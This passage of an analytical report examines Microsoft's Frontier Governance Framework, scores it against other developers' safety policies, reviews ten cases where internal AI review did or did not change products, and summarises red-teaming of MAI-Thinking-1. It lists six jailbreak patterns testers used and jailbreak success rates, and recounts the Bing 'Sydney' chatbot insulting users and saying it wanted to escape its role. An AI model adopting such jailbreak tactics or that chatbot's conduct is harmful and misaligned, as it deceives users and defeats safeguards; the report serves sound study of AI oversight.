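| Testing | "adversarial testing and systematic measurement"; "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" | Earlier program for the first phrase; other developers for the second |
| Thresholds | "low, medium, high, or critical" | Other developers and the Seoul commitments |
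| Mitigations | "abuse monitoring"; "Model weights are encrypted"; "we will pause development and deployment" | Earlier program for monitoring; security practice for encryption; Seoul commitments for the pause |
| Sign-off | "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" | Earlier program |
| Appeal or challenge | No appeal; staff can use "existing internal reporting channels" | Company-wide practice |
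| Audit | "independent internal audit and board oversight" | Company-wide practice |
| Reporting | Results "shared publicly"; further reports "as required by regulation" | Earlier program for publication; law for reports to authorities |

Testing has one of the clearest links to the earlier program. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing for the OECD, describes two ways of testing all kinds of AI. In adversarial testing, people attack a system to find out what can go wrong, and in systematic measurement, software runs many more tests to find out how often it does. Microsoft uses the same two terms in the framework for tests of dangerous capabilities. The filing came two months after the framework, but the practices are older. The AI Red Team dates from 2018, and in February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, a tool that generates variations on an attack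 and scores the results.

Capability elicitation has no obvious equivalent in the earlier program. A team working under version 2 of the Standard tested whether its product was good enough for the intended uses. It had no reason to retrain the product to make it more dangerous, which elicitation can involve. Elicitation is probably Microsoft's largest addition to its testing methods, though other developers had already described this kind of work in their own policies.

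Microsoft kept the earlier program's two-stage triage, which puts most products through routine checks and sends a minority to specialists, but changed the sorting criteria. The earlier program sorts products mainly by their use and the people they could affect, while the framework sorts models by legal category and then by general ability.

METR found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including Microsoft's. Microsoft's terms are close to those of its main AI partner, OpenAI, whose policy has "Tracked" categories of risk with High and Critical levels. But the two companies had been using capability levels to trigger joint reviews since 2021, and Microsoft may have helped to develop the idea. The Standard contributed less to the thresholds. Its release criteria let each team choose its own targets, whereas the framework applies one set of risk levels to every model that gets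 its deeper assessment.

Microsoft's frontier framework combines old and new safeguards. Its "deployment guidance" serves much the same purpose as the Transparency Notes Microsoft already gave customers, and releasing a model first to trusted users resembles the restricted access to Custom Neural Voice. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests was common across the industry. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, used the same label, "harm refusal", in a policy that includes benchmark scores from mid-2024. Protecting model weights was also standard, and METR found it in 11 policies.

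The approval process is the part of the framework's governance that most clearly comes from the earlier program. As in a Sensitive Uses review, specialists prepare the evidence and senior executives decide. But in a difficult Sensitive Uses case, a panel from research, policy and engineering reviews the case before senior leaders do, whereas under the framework, staff send their recommendation straight to the executive officers or their delegates.

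Nobody has a formal right to contest the recommendation. An engineer who thought colleagues had rated a model's risk too low could report the concern, anonymously if necessary, and Microsoft promises protection from retaliation. The company does not say who would respond to the engineer or whether the release would wait for a response.

### What Microsoft names and what it leaves out

The 2026 framework refers several times to Microsoft's "broader AI governance program". It mentions the Chief Responsible AI Officer once, and "Responsible AI Program requirements" in its tables of risk levels. It never mentions Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, the Responsible AI Standard or the Sensitive Uses review.

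The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to Microsoft's practices but has no stated role in deciding whether to release a particular model. However, the officer could be one of the unnamed executives or delegates who make that decision.

The Responsible AI Program has a larger role. Microsoft may deploy a model with a low or medium rating "in line with" the program's requirements, so any frontier model that the framework does not hold back still goes through the program's ordinary review before release, even if it has passed a test for weapons capabilities. The program also covers risks outside the framework, such as discrimination.

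The connection is weaker for the most dangerous models. For those rated high or critical, Microsoft calls for "further review" in its tables but does not say who would do it. A model that could help someone make a weapon would seem to meet the injury trigger for a Sensitive Uses review, so the Office should be notified. But in its OECD filing, Microsoft lists sensitive uses and tracked capabilities as separate categories and mentions notifying the Office only for sensitive uses.

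The names may be missing for an innocent reason. Companies reorganise, and a policy that refers to "Executive Officers" does not need rewriting when a committee changes its name or role. The state laws also discourage specific promises, since if Microsoft had promised that Aether would examine every high-risk model, skipping that step could be a violation.

The vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to check whether Microsoft's most experienced reviewers take part. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the Council, the Office and the Standard's new requirements for frontier models. These descriptions make it likely that the same people work on both systems, but they do not commit Microsoft to involving any particular body in a frontier decision.

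### The changes that Microsoft attributes to law

In the change log, Microsoft describes the February 2026 revision as an update following the completion of the EU's Code of Practice and the New York and California acts. Of the six changes it lists, it explicitly attributes two to regulation: the new rule on which models to screen and the new schedule for updating the framework. It attributes a third, repeating the deeper assessment less often, to "emerging industry standards". The other three are the addition of two capabilities, the definition of a substantially fine-tuned model, and edits for clarity.

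None of the six entries mentions a lesson from the earlier program. In the transparency report, Microsoft adds that the revision reflected feedback from people inside and outside the company, so staff with years of product review experience may well have influenced it. Still, the company publicly attributes the revision mainly to the law.

The two influences may have worked together in the case of harmful manipulation. The AI Red Team published its automated scammer a month before the first framework, but Microsoft didn't begin tracking manipulation until a year later, after the EU had finished its code. This suggests that the earlier program let Microsoft notice at least a small-scale version of a risk well before it accepted a formal duty to track it.

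Since then, the framework has also influenced the earlier program, whose rebuilt Standard includes requirements for frontier models. An employee following the company's general AI rules should now meet the frontier rules as part of the same process.

### How the first version compared with other developers' policies

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for discretionary wording such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. The table shows Microsoft's results beside the median and the results of the three companies that scored higher on governance.

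| Group | Microsoft | Median | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 26% | 32% | 17% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% | 38% | 24% |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 49% | 35% | 38% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% | 33% | 24% |

Microsoft tied with Amazon for sixth place, with an overall score equal to the median. All 12 companies scored poorly against the standards of older industries, which Stelling and colleagues chose as a demanding benchmark. The comparison between companies is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

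If the earlier program had prepared Microsoft well, its governance should have scored well, and on some criteria it did. Microsoft had the highest score for assigning responsibility for risks (75%), for internal audit (50%) and for describing its governance structure to outsiders (90%). It also scored 75% for its rules on release decisions, tied with five other companies, and 75% for letting staff raise concerns safely, behind only Anthropic and G42.

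The score for assigning responsibility looks generous. The criterion requires a clearly defined owner for every key risk, but the evidence was Microsoft's statement that "Executive Officers" or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft did not name the officers or say which of them was responsible for weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. The audit score is also limited, because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine how well the controls work or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

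Microsoft scored 0% for a management risk committee, a committee to advise managers on risk, people assigned to challenge managers, a central risk function and a procedure for escalating incidents. These scores are surprising because Microsoft already had most of these structures. Its Responsible AI Council brings together senior managers, Aether advises them, the Office works as a central team, and the Microsoft Security Response Center handles incidents, but Microsoft did not give these bodies a role in the framework.

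The three companies with higher governance scores were more specific:

- Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions on training and release. It also commits to outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, and sends reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to its board and to a separate trust.
- G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four named positions, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. It also promises a yearly external audit.
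- OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to its leaders. A committee of its board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's leaders can act without the advisory group, and Anthropic's outside reviewers check procedure, not whether the safeguards work. But both arrangements make clear who is supposed to examine a decision before or after the executives make it. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was clearer about this than Microsoft, which had been running an AI governance program since about 2016.

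The study's published weights allow a rough estimate of how much the omissions lowered Microsoft's scores. Its governance score would have risen from 25% to about 39%, slightly above G42's and OpenAI's, if the company had described the frontier roles of the Council, Aether, the Office, its incident teams and the board's committee well enough to earn 50% on each of the five matching criteria. Its overall score would have risen only from 18% to about 22%.

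Better descriptions of Microsoft's existing bodies would therefore have fixed much of the governance problem but little of the rest. Such descriptions would be accurate only if those bodies do this work for frontier models, which the framework leaves unclear.

### Where experience did not carry over

Microsoft scored 7% on identifying risks, tied with Cohere and Naver for the lowest score in that group. It received 0% on publishing risk models because it mentioned "mapping" risks but didn't describe how a model's abilities could lead to a disaster. It also received 0% on explaining how to build such risk models.

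Other companies had shown that more detail was possible. Meta described specific scenarios, including one in which AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. xAI set out five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI's assistance. Both companies scored below 50% on risk modeling, but their readers could at least see what they were worried about.

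This result counts against the claim that the earlier program prepared Microsoft. Under the Standard, product teams had spent years writing down who predictable failures might harm and how. Modeling the risk of a cyberattack requires different experts but is a similar exercise. Microsoft could have included at least one worked example in its first framework without revealing dangerous information.

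Microsoft also scored below the median for analysing risks. It received 10% for numerical thresholds, because it had chosen qualitative ones, and 25% for its promise to pause, because it did not say what would make a pause necessary. No company scored above 50% on that promise. The whole industry was weak in these areas, and the earlier program offered little help because its teams set targets for individual products rather than limits on the chance of a catastrophe.

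Microsoft did better on treating risks, with the third-highest score. It earned 49% for measures to prevent the theft of models, compared with 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also earned 75% for matching its elicitation work to the resources of likely attackers. But it scored only 5%, just below the median of 6%, for plans to show that a model capable of great harm would still be safe.

Microsoft did well where it could draw on the ordinary resources of a large company, such as senior executives with clear authority, internal auditors, confidential reporting and strong computer security. It did worst where it had to explain a specific catastrophe or say how much risk was too much. Much of what the frontier framework usefully inherited may therefore have come from Microsoft's age and size, and less from its work on responsible AI.

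### How far the scores can be trusted

The study graded the February 2025 version, and Microsoft has since changed several of the passages on which its scores were based. In the 2026 version, Microsoft says it builds risk models for each tracked capability, uses open-ended red teaming to look for new dangers, and has procedures for serious incidents. It also commits more firmly to outside evaluators. These changes would probably raise its scores for identifying risks and handling incidents, though Microsoft still has not published the risk models.

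Other scores would probably fall. Microsoft earned 75% for how often it tests models, partly because it promised to repeat the deeper assessment every six months, but it has dropped that promise. It earned 90% for describing its governance, partly for a six-monthly review of the framework, which is now yearly. The new version still has no management risk committee, advisory committee or formal process for challenging a release decision, so the gaps most relevant to the earlier program remain.

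Stelling and colleagues also graded what companies wrote, not what they did. This can overrate a company, and they give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised. Microsoft is more likely to be underrated, because it describes Aether, the Council and the Sensitive Uses panel in other documents, which the study excluded so that companies with many publications would not have an advantage. A low score for Microsoft can mean that a safeguard does not exist, or that Microsoft has it and chose not to promise it.

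The study's scores rely on judgment, and some depend on close reading. Microsoft received 10% for oversight by a board committee, on the reasoning that its corporate governance could be expected to involve the board. But the February 2025 text of Microsoft's framework mentions "board oversight" in the sentence that the study quotes in part. Taking that mention into account might not have changed the score, because the criterion requires a committee and Microsoft did not name one.

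The study also discloses a conflict of interest. It was done at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall and received 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally fit SaferAI's criteria. The conflict does not affect Microsoft's own scores, and leaving G42 out would lower the median governance score from 20% to 18%. But the conflict does make G42 a less independent example of what Microsoft could have done.

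The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does not cover Microsoft. It grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C.

The index collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so its reviewers could have considered Microsoft's revised framework if they had included the company. The Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks from five of the nine companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions. Microsoft's 2026 framework has the first two weaknesses, since its thresholds are qualitative and it includes no commitment to an external audit of compliance. It is somewhat better on authority because executive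 officers make the final decision, but they can delegate it to people the framework does not identify.

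## Whether internal review has stopped or changed products

Microsoft's executives can refuse a product under the earlier program and hold back a model under the Frontier Governance Framework. The company has published little about how often they do either. The best public evidence comes from ten decisions between 2018 and 2025 in which someone inside or outside Microsoft objected to an AI product or deal.

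None of the ten involved a catastrophic risk. They are still relevant, because a company that will not delay a launch over a harm it can see may be even less willing to delay one over a harm that may never happen. A much larger danger might get more attention from executives, but the evidence for it would be weaker and the lost sales could be greater.

### Facial recognition deals and the police

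In April 2019 Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a law enforcement agency in California. The agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019), Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities more often than other people because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

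Microsoft had also turned down a deal to put facial recognition on cameras across a capital city. ID Tech reports that the nonprofit Freedom House rates the country as not free, and that Microsoft feared the system would suppress freedom of assembly. But the company sold the technology to an American prison, where the setting was more contained, and Smith did not rule out sales to police. Microsoft was judging particular uses, as the Sensitive Uses review is meant to do.

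In its 2021 account of the program, Microsoft credited that review with the California decision. Reviewers had found the use of live facial recognition by patrol officers premature, and Microsoft dated this red line to 2018. This is the clearest public example of the process working as designed, because specialists examined a deal before anyone signed it and the company gave up the sale. Outside researchers had published evidence that such software made more mistakes with women and minorities, but the proposed contract wasn't publicly known, so no newspaper or protest group was campaigning against it.

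Claims Journal reports that a Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers, so outsiders don't know the customers' version of events, the size of the contracts, or how much revenue Microsoft gave up by refusing them. A single police agency is a minor customer for a company with yearly revenue of over $100 billion, but a camera network for a capital city could have been worth much more.

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Amazon had acted the day before and that IBM had also barred police from using its technology. Smith added that Microsoft was not selling the technology to those departments at the time, so the company gave up only possible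 future sales.

The protests and the competitors' announcements almost certainly determined the timing. Earlier internal decisions probably made it easier for Microsoft to follow, since reviewers had already rejected one of the main police uses. The promise covered police departments in the United States but did not mention federal agencies or foreign police forces.

### Withdrawing emotion inference

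Since late 2015, Microsoft had offered developers software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. On 21 June 2022, the day it published version 2 of the Standard, it announced that it would retire this feature, along with others that guessed attributes such as age and gender. Microsoft closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It kept the option of using such features in controlled accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

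Natasha Crampton explained the decision by citing experts inside and outside the company, who had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are and that a guess that works in one region, group or setting may not work in another. The experts had also raised privacy concerns. No single scandal forced Microsoft to act that month, and some customers had built products on the feature. Internal review seems to have contributed a good deal to the decision, though outside scientists had supplied much of the argument.

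It is also the only one of the ten cases in which Microsoft permanently withdrew a feature already on general sale. But by then the feature had been available for more than six years, and a prominent group of psychologists had published a critical review of the science in 2019. A slow withdrawal is tolerable when the harm is a series of bad guesses, because the guesses stop when the software is withdrawn, but it would be far less useful if a model had already helped someone design a weapon.

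### The joint safety board and the test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran with OpenAI, was the closest thing Microsoft had to a release gate for frontier models before 2025. Microsoft told the British government that the board had to review these models before their first release, and that its job included finding out what they could do.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in a New York Times article in June 2024. Microsoft denied the claim. On the day the article appeared, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article, and treated the charges as thin.

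Microsoft then changed its account. Its spokesman told The New York Times that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the American legislators Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (2024) wrote that the reversal followed the former employee's report and press scrutiny, and asked whether OpenAI had altered its reviews since "Microsoft's admission".

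*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors about the test either. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one. The summary does not say whether the joint board had rejected the other two or had yet to consider them.

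Members of the public were using GPT-4, then a frontier model, before the people responsible for approving the test had reviewed it. The test may have done little damage, since it was small and GPT-4 was much less capable than the models of 2026. Staff may also have thought that a limited experiment did not count as a release. Microsoft's first denial suggests that its spokesman either had no reliable record of what happened or did not check it. When Microsoft described the board to the British government in 2023, it gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed and left out the unapproved test.

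This case is the most worrying of the ten for catastrophic risk, even though the visible harm was slight. If staff can deploy a model without going through review, the quality of the review hardly matters.

A related allegation came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers accused Altman of releasing another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and of falsely telling others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. An expert witness answered questions on the assumption that this was true, but that testimony does not prove it. The allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct and does not show whether Microsoft reviewed the model itself before selling it.

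### The Bing chatbot's launch

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. The public did not know that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until Microsoft confirmed it five weeks later (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's tests before the launch had covered both ordinary use and deliberate attacks.

Within days the chatbot was insulting users and making false claims. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it called itself Sydney, told Roose it loved him and wrote that it wanted to escape its role as a search engine. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, similarly told Axios that a company has to put a product out and test it with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern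 Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes and criticises Mehdi's remarks.

Microsoft had already done that, and at least one person had complained. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, left on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. Gupta reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude and, when threatened with a complaint, had replied that nobody would listen. According to Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post, the Microsoft representative who answered did not know what was going on.

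Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but they resemble what users saw in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. It is not clear whether Gupta was talking to one of those models or to the early GPT-4.

The complaint weakens Scott's defence. Laboratory testing may well have missed the problem, but a public test seems to have revealed it, and Microsoft either did not pass the complaint to the right people or launched anyway. Version 2 of the Standard, then five months old, required teams to have a procedure for customer complaints.

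Microsoft may have received a second warning. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cautioned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased model. That report relies on people familiar with the companies' tense partnership, so it deserves less weight than the public forum post.

Microsoft did not withdraw the chatbot. About ten days after the launch, it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day because, it said, long sessions could confuse the model. In its submission to the British government, Microsoft lists both the limits on conversation length and the gradual release among the steps it took to manage Bing's risks. The gradual release, which Microsoft had planned in advance, reduced the number of people who encountered Sydney, but Microsoft limited conversation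 length only after public embarrassment.

Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing the tests in India or what it might have learned from them, since transparency is one of the company's six principles. Semafor also acknowledged Microsoft's record as a leader in AI ethics.

Mehdi's approach makes some sense when the worst result is an upsetting conversation, because users find faults that testers miss and the company can fix the product afterwards. It does not help with catastrophic risk, where a company cannot wait for an accident before fixing the product.

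### Closing the Ethics and Society team

On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team that it was closing the team. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that the team once had 30 members and was down to seven. 80 Level notes that Microsoft had moved most of the others to different jobs. It adds that five months before the closure, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president for AI, had assured those who stayed that the team was "evolving".

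The team helped designers and engineers apply the principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the story, cites current and former employees who said the closure left nobody dedicated to that work. Platformer also obtained a recording of Montgomery telling staff that Scott and Satya Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

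The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by imitating their work. Team members suggested blocking requests that named living artists. In the same article, employees told Platformer that Microsoft did not adopt this suggestion before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes but rejected that one.

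Microsoft responded to criticism of the closure by saying that its other bodies remained and had grown. In the statement printed by International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, the company said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Its later staff figures support this.

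The reply is convincing about headcount but less so about the team's work, because a larger Office can write more rules without anyone helping designers apply them. Product teams might have taken over that work, but their staff answer to managers who want to ship the product. The layoffs affected about 10,000 people across Microsoft, and nothing public shows that executives chose this team because of its warnings. But the closure did remove some of the people most likely to object early, when the company was releasing its most capable products yet.

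### An engineer's warnings about Copilot Designer

In late 2023, Microsoft software engineer Shane Jones began testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, outside his normal duties. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, Jones found, in some cases from harmless requests. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter calling for OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

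O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones then met congressional staff in February 2024 and wrote to US regulators and Microsoft's board of directors on 6 March. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for all ages.

Microsoft disputed part of Jones's account, saying that it had investigated his reports and that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in its own products. It also urged employees to use its internal channels. Yet within days of the news coverage, the tool was refusing several of the requests that he and reporters had tried.

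Jones had raised his concerns internally for about three months, and the visible change to the filters came after he went outside the company. Microsoft may have planned the change before the publicity, but if the filters were already adequate, it had little reason to tighten them that week. No company can withdraw a product every time an employee objects. However, the framework also relies on "existing internal reporting channels" for employees who think colleagues have underrated a model's danger, and Jones's experience suggests that an employee can submit a warning through those channels without gaining much influence over the product.

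### The delay of Recall

Recall, a feature for new Windows computers, takes frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity in ordinary language. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it on 18 June. The software ran on the user's computer and did not send the screenshots to Microsoft, and the company presented this as a privacy protection.

Security researchers who examined early copies of Recall found that it kept the text from its screenshots in a database that other software on the machine could read. One published a tool that extracted the text. A thief or an abusive partner who got into the computer could have searched months of messages and passwords. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft about the safeguards.

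On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, and that it would encrypt the data and require users to prove their identity before searching. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch. After a preview for volunteers, it began a general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

Delaying Recall was a real setback for Microsoft, because the feature was one of the main selling points of a new line of computers from several manufacturers. The decision shows that executives will delay a prominent product when they accept that it is unsafe. But nothing public suggests that internal reviewers persuaded them. Outsiders using ordinary methods took a few weeks to find the flaw, in a version Microsoft had planned to sell.

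The researchers could do this because they had a copy of the software. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a frontier model for weapons knowledge before its release, since few have the access, specialist training or legal means to test it. Microsoft or the evaluators it invites would have to find such a flaw.

### Israeli military surveillance

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It said the system began operating in 2022. CTech writes that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, reportedly described its goal as "a million calls an hour".

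In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft announced that it had looked into its Israeli contracts and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In an update to that statement on 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine The Guardian's allegations with help from a technical consultancy.

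On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. Smith told employees about the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and said The Guardian's article had prompted the review. CTech reports that the reviewers examined contracts, financial statements and internal messages, but not the unit's own data, and found evidence supporting parts of the article, namely Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

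The review was serious once it began. Microsoft hired outsiders, let them examine its business records and acted against a government customer before the review was finished. But it kept the rest of its relationship with the ministry, and GeekWire notes that it continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. GeekWire also cites The Guardian's report that the unit moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, in which case Microsoft stopped hosting the surveillance but did not end it.

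The earlier program had little chance of catching this after the sale. Microsoft does not normally read what its customers store, for good privacy reasons, and a contract mainly for storage may not have looked like an AI project that needed a Sensitive Uses review. But the reviewers found evidence in Microsoft's own records within seven weeks, so the company already had relevant information that nobody had put together.

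A customer's misuse of a frontier model might be easier to detect, because Microsoft can monitor requests to models that it runs. Someone at Microsoft would still have to check those requests, and the company would have to act against an important customer before a newspaper reported the misuse.

### What the tally shows

The table sorts the ten cases by what seems to have decided each one. The last column is a judgment, because outside criticism and internal argument usually overlap.

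| Case | Who raised the concern | Stage | What Microsoft did | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California police deal, 2018 | Internal reviewers | Before sale | Refused | Internal review |
| Cameras in a capital city, by 2019 | Microsoft, by Smith's account | Before sale | Refused | Internal decision |
| US police sales, 2020 | Protesters and civil rights groups | No current sales | Halted until a national law | Outside events |
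| Emotion inference, 2022 | Internal and outside experts | On sale for over six years | Withdrew it | Both |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A former OpenAI employee, two years later | Live test | Ran it, with approval afterwards | Nobody reviewed it in time |
| Bing Image Creator, by 2023 | Ethics and Society team | Before launch | Launched it with changes, by Microsoft's account | Disputed |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | A user in India and reportedly OpenAI, then the press | Before and after launch | Launched, then limited conversations | Outside pressure |
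| Copilot Designer, 2024 | A Microsoft engineer | On sale | Kept it and blocked some requests | Probably outside pressure |
| Recall, 2024 | Security researchers | Announced, not yet on sale | Redesigned and delayed it | Outside pressure |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Journalists and employees | In use | Disabled some services | Outside pressure |

Internal judgment clearly determined the outcome in two cases and contributed to it in a third. Outside events or pressure determined the outcome in five. On this simple count, Microsoft's reviewers look weak, especially after 2022, when the company began to compete hard in generative AI.

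The count is a poor guide to how often review works because the ten cases are not a fair sample. Stopped deals are less likely to become public, since Microsoft and the customer both have reasons to keep quiet and journalists have no product to examine. Millions of people may see a problem that reviewers miss in a popular product. According to Eric Horvitz's website, reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit deals, but he does not give a number.

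The public record contains two internal refusals and five failures or doubtful cases (the India test, the Bing chatbot, Copilot Designer, Recall and the Israeli contract). This record could reflect very different true totals, depending on how often each kind of case becomes public. Using hypothetical rates, if one refusal in 50 and half of all failures become public, there would be about 100 refusals and 10 failures. If half of all refusals and one failure in ten become public, there would be about 4 refusals and 50 failures.

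Failures can also stay hidden. The surveillance system had reportedly run for about three years before The Guardian described it, and the India test stayed out of the news for nearly two years. Journalists and researchers can examine a chatbot or a Windows feature far more easily than a private contract, so consumer products are probably overrepresented among the known failures.

Smart Impression and Copilot Voice both gained safeguards during review, which is evidence that reviewers can change a product before launch. But Microsoft chose these examples for its transparency reports, so they are biased toward showing that review works, and in both cases the changes let the product go on sale.

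Conclusions about what happened within a case depend less on how the cases were selected. In the Bing case, a warning before the launch did not stop the product. With Copilot Designer, an employee raised the problem months before Microsoft visibly responded. These cases show that a concern can reach Microsoft without reaching anyone who will act on it, but they do not show how common such failures are.

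The record also contains no example of internal reviewers, without outside pressure, cancelling or long delaying a major product that executives wanted to launch. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, since such a decision would be good publicity for the program. But Microsoft might also have kept one private, because announcing a cancelled product would reveal the company's plans and might embarrass the team that built it. The two known refusals took place before July 2019, when Microsoft's count of Sensitive Uses cases begins. Microsoft could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing the outcomes of the cases since then, which it could do without naming customers.

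## What testing Microsoft's own advanced models received

Outsiders could try the new Bing themselves, but for the MAI models they depend much more on what Microsoft publishes about its own tests. In June 2026 the company released a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, and in July a model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first cybersecurity model. Testers attacked both models at length, but Microsoft describes structured tests of a dangerous ability only for the cybersecurity model. Neither model's card mentions the Frontier Governance Framework.

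### Fifteen rounds of attacks on MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with nearly a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that uses only about 35 billion of them for each piece of text. Microsoft trained the model from scratch, without using the outputs of other companies' models.

Microsoft's safety researchers and outside annotators attacked successive versions of the model in fifteen engagements, covering more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. In each scenario, a tester had 5 to 10 turns of conversation to reach a goal, such as getting the model to produce content about self-harm. The extra turns matter because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply if the tester works up to it gradually.

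Most of the testers' successes followed six patterns: they started with an innocent pretext and escalated, wrapped the request in a story, claimed a professional qualification, invented an official-looking document, got around clues that the user was a child, or kept asking the model to expand an answer it had hedged. Microsoft used these findings in further training. In the categories it had prioritized for repair, the rate of successful attacks fell by roughly 22% between the pre-fix versions and the final candidate. The rate fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health.

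Those are relative reductions, and Microsoft does not give the starting rates. A fall from 50% to 39% and a fall from 5% to 3.9% would both be 22% reductions. The company's separate jailbreak test is easier to interpret because Microsoft reports absolute rates and includes rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft built about 9,500 attack prompts from 2,500 harmful scenarios and measured how often the prompts succeeded against each model.

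| Kind of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined, or a change of language | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt or run over several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 performed about as well as its rivals, which had the help of their providers' safety filters. By industry standards, this is a respectable result for a company's early work on large reasoning models, but the more sophisticated attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time against all four models.

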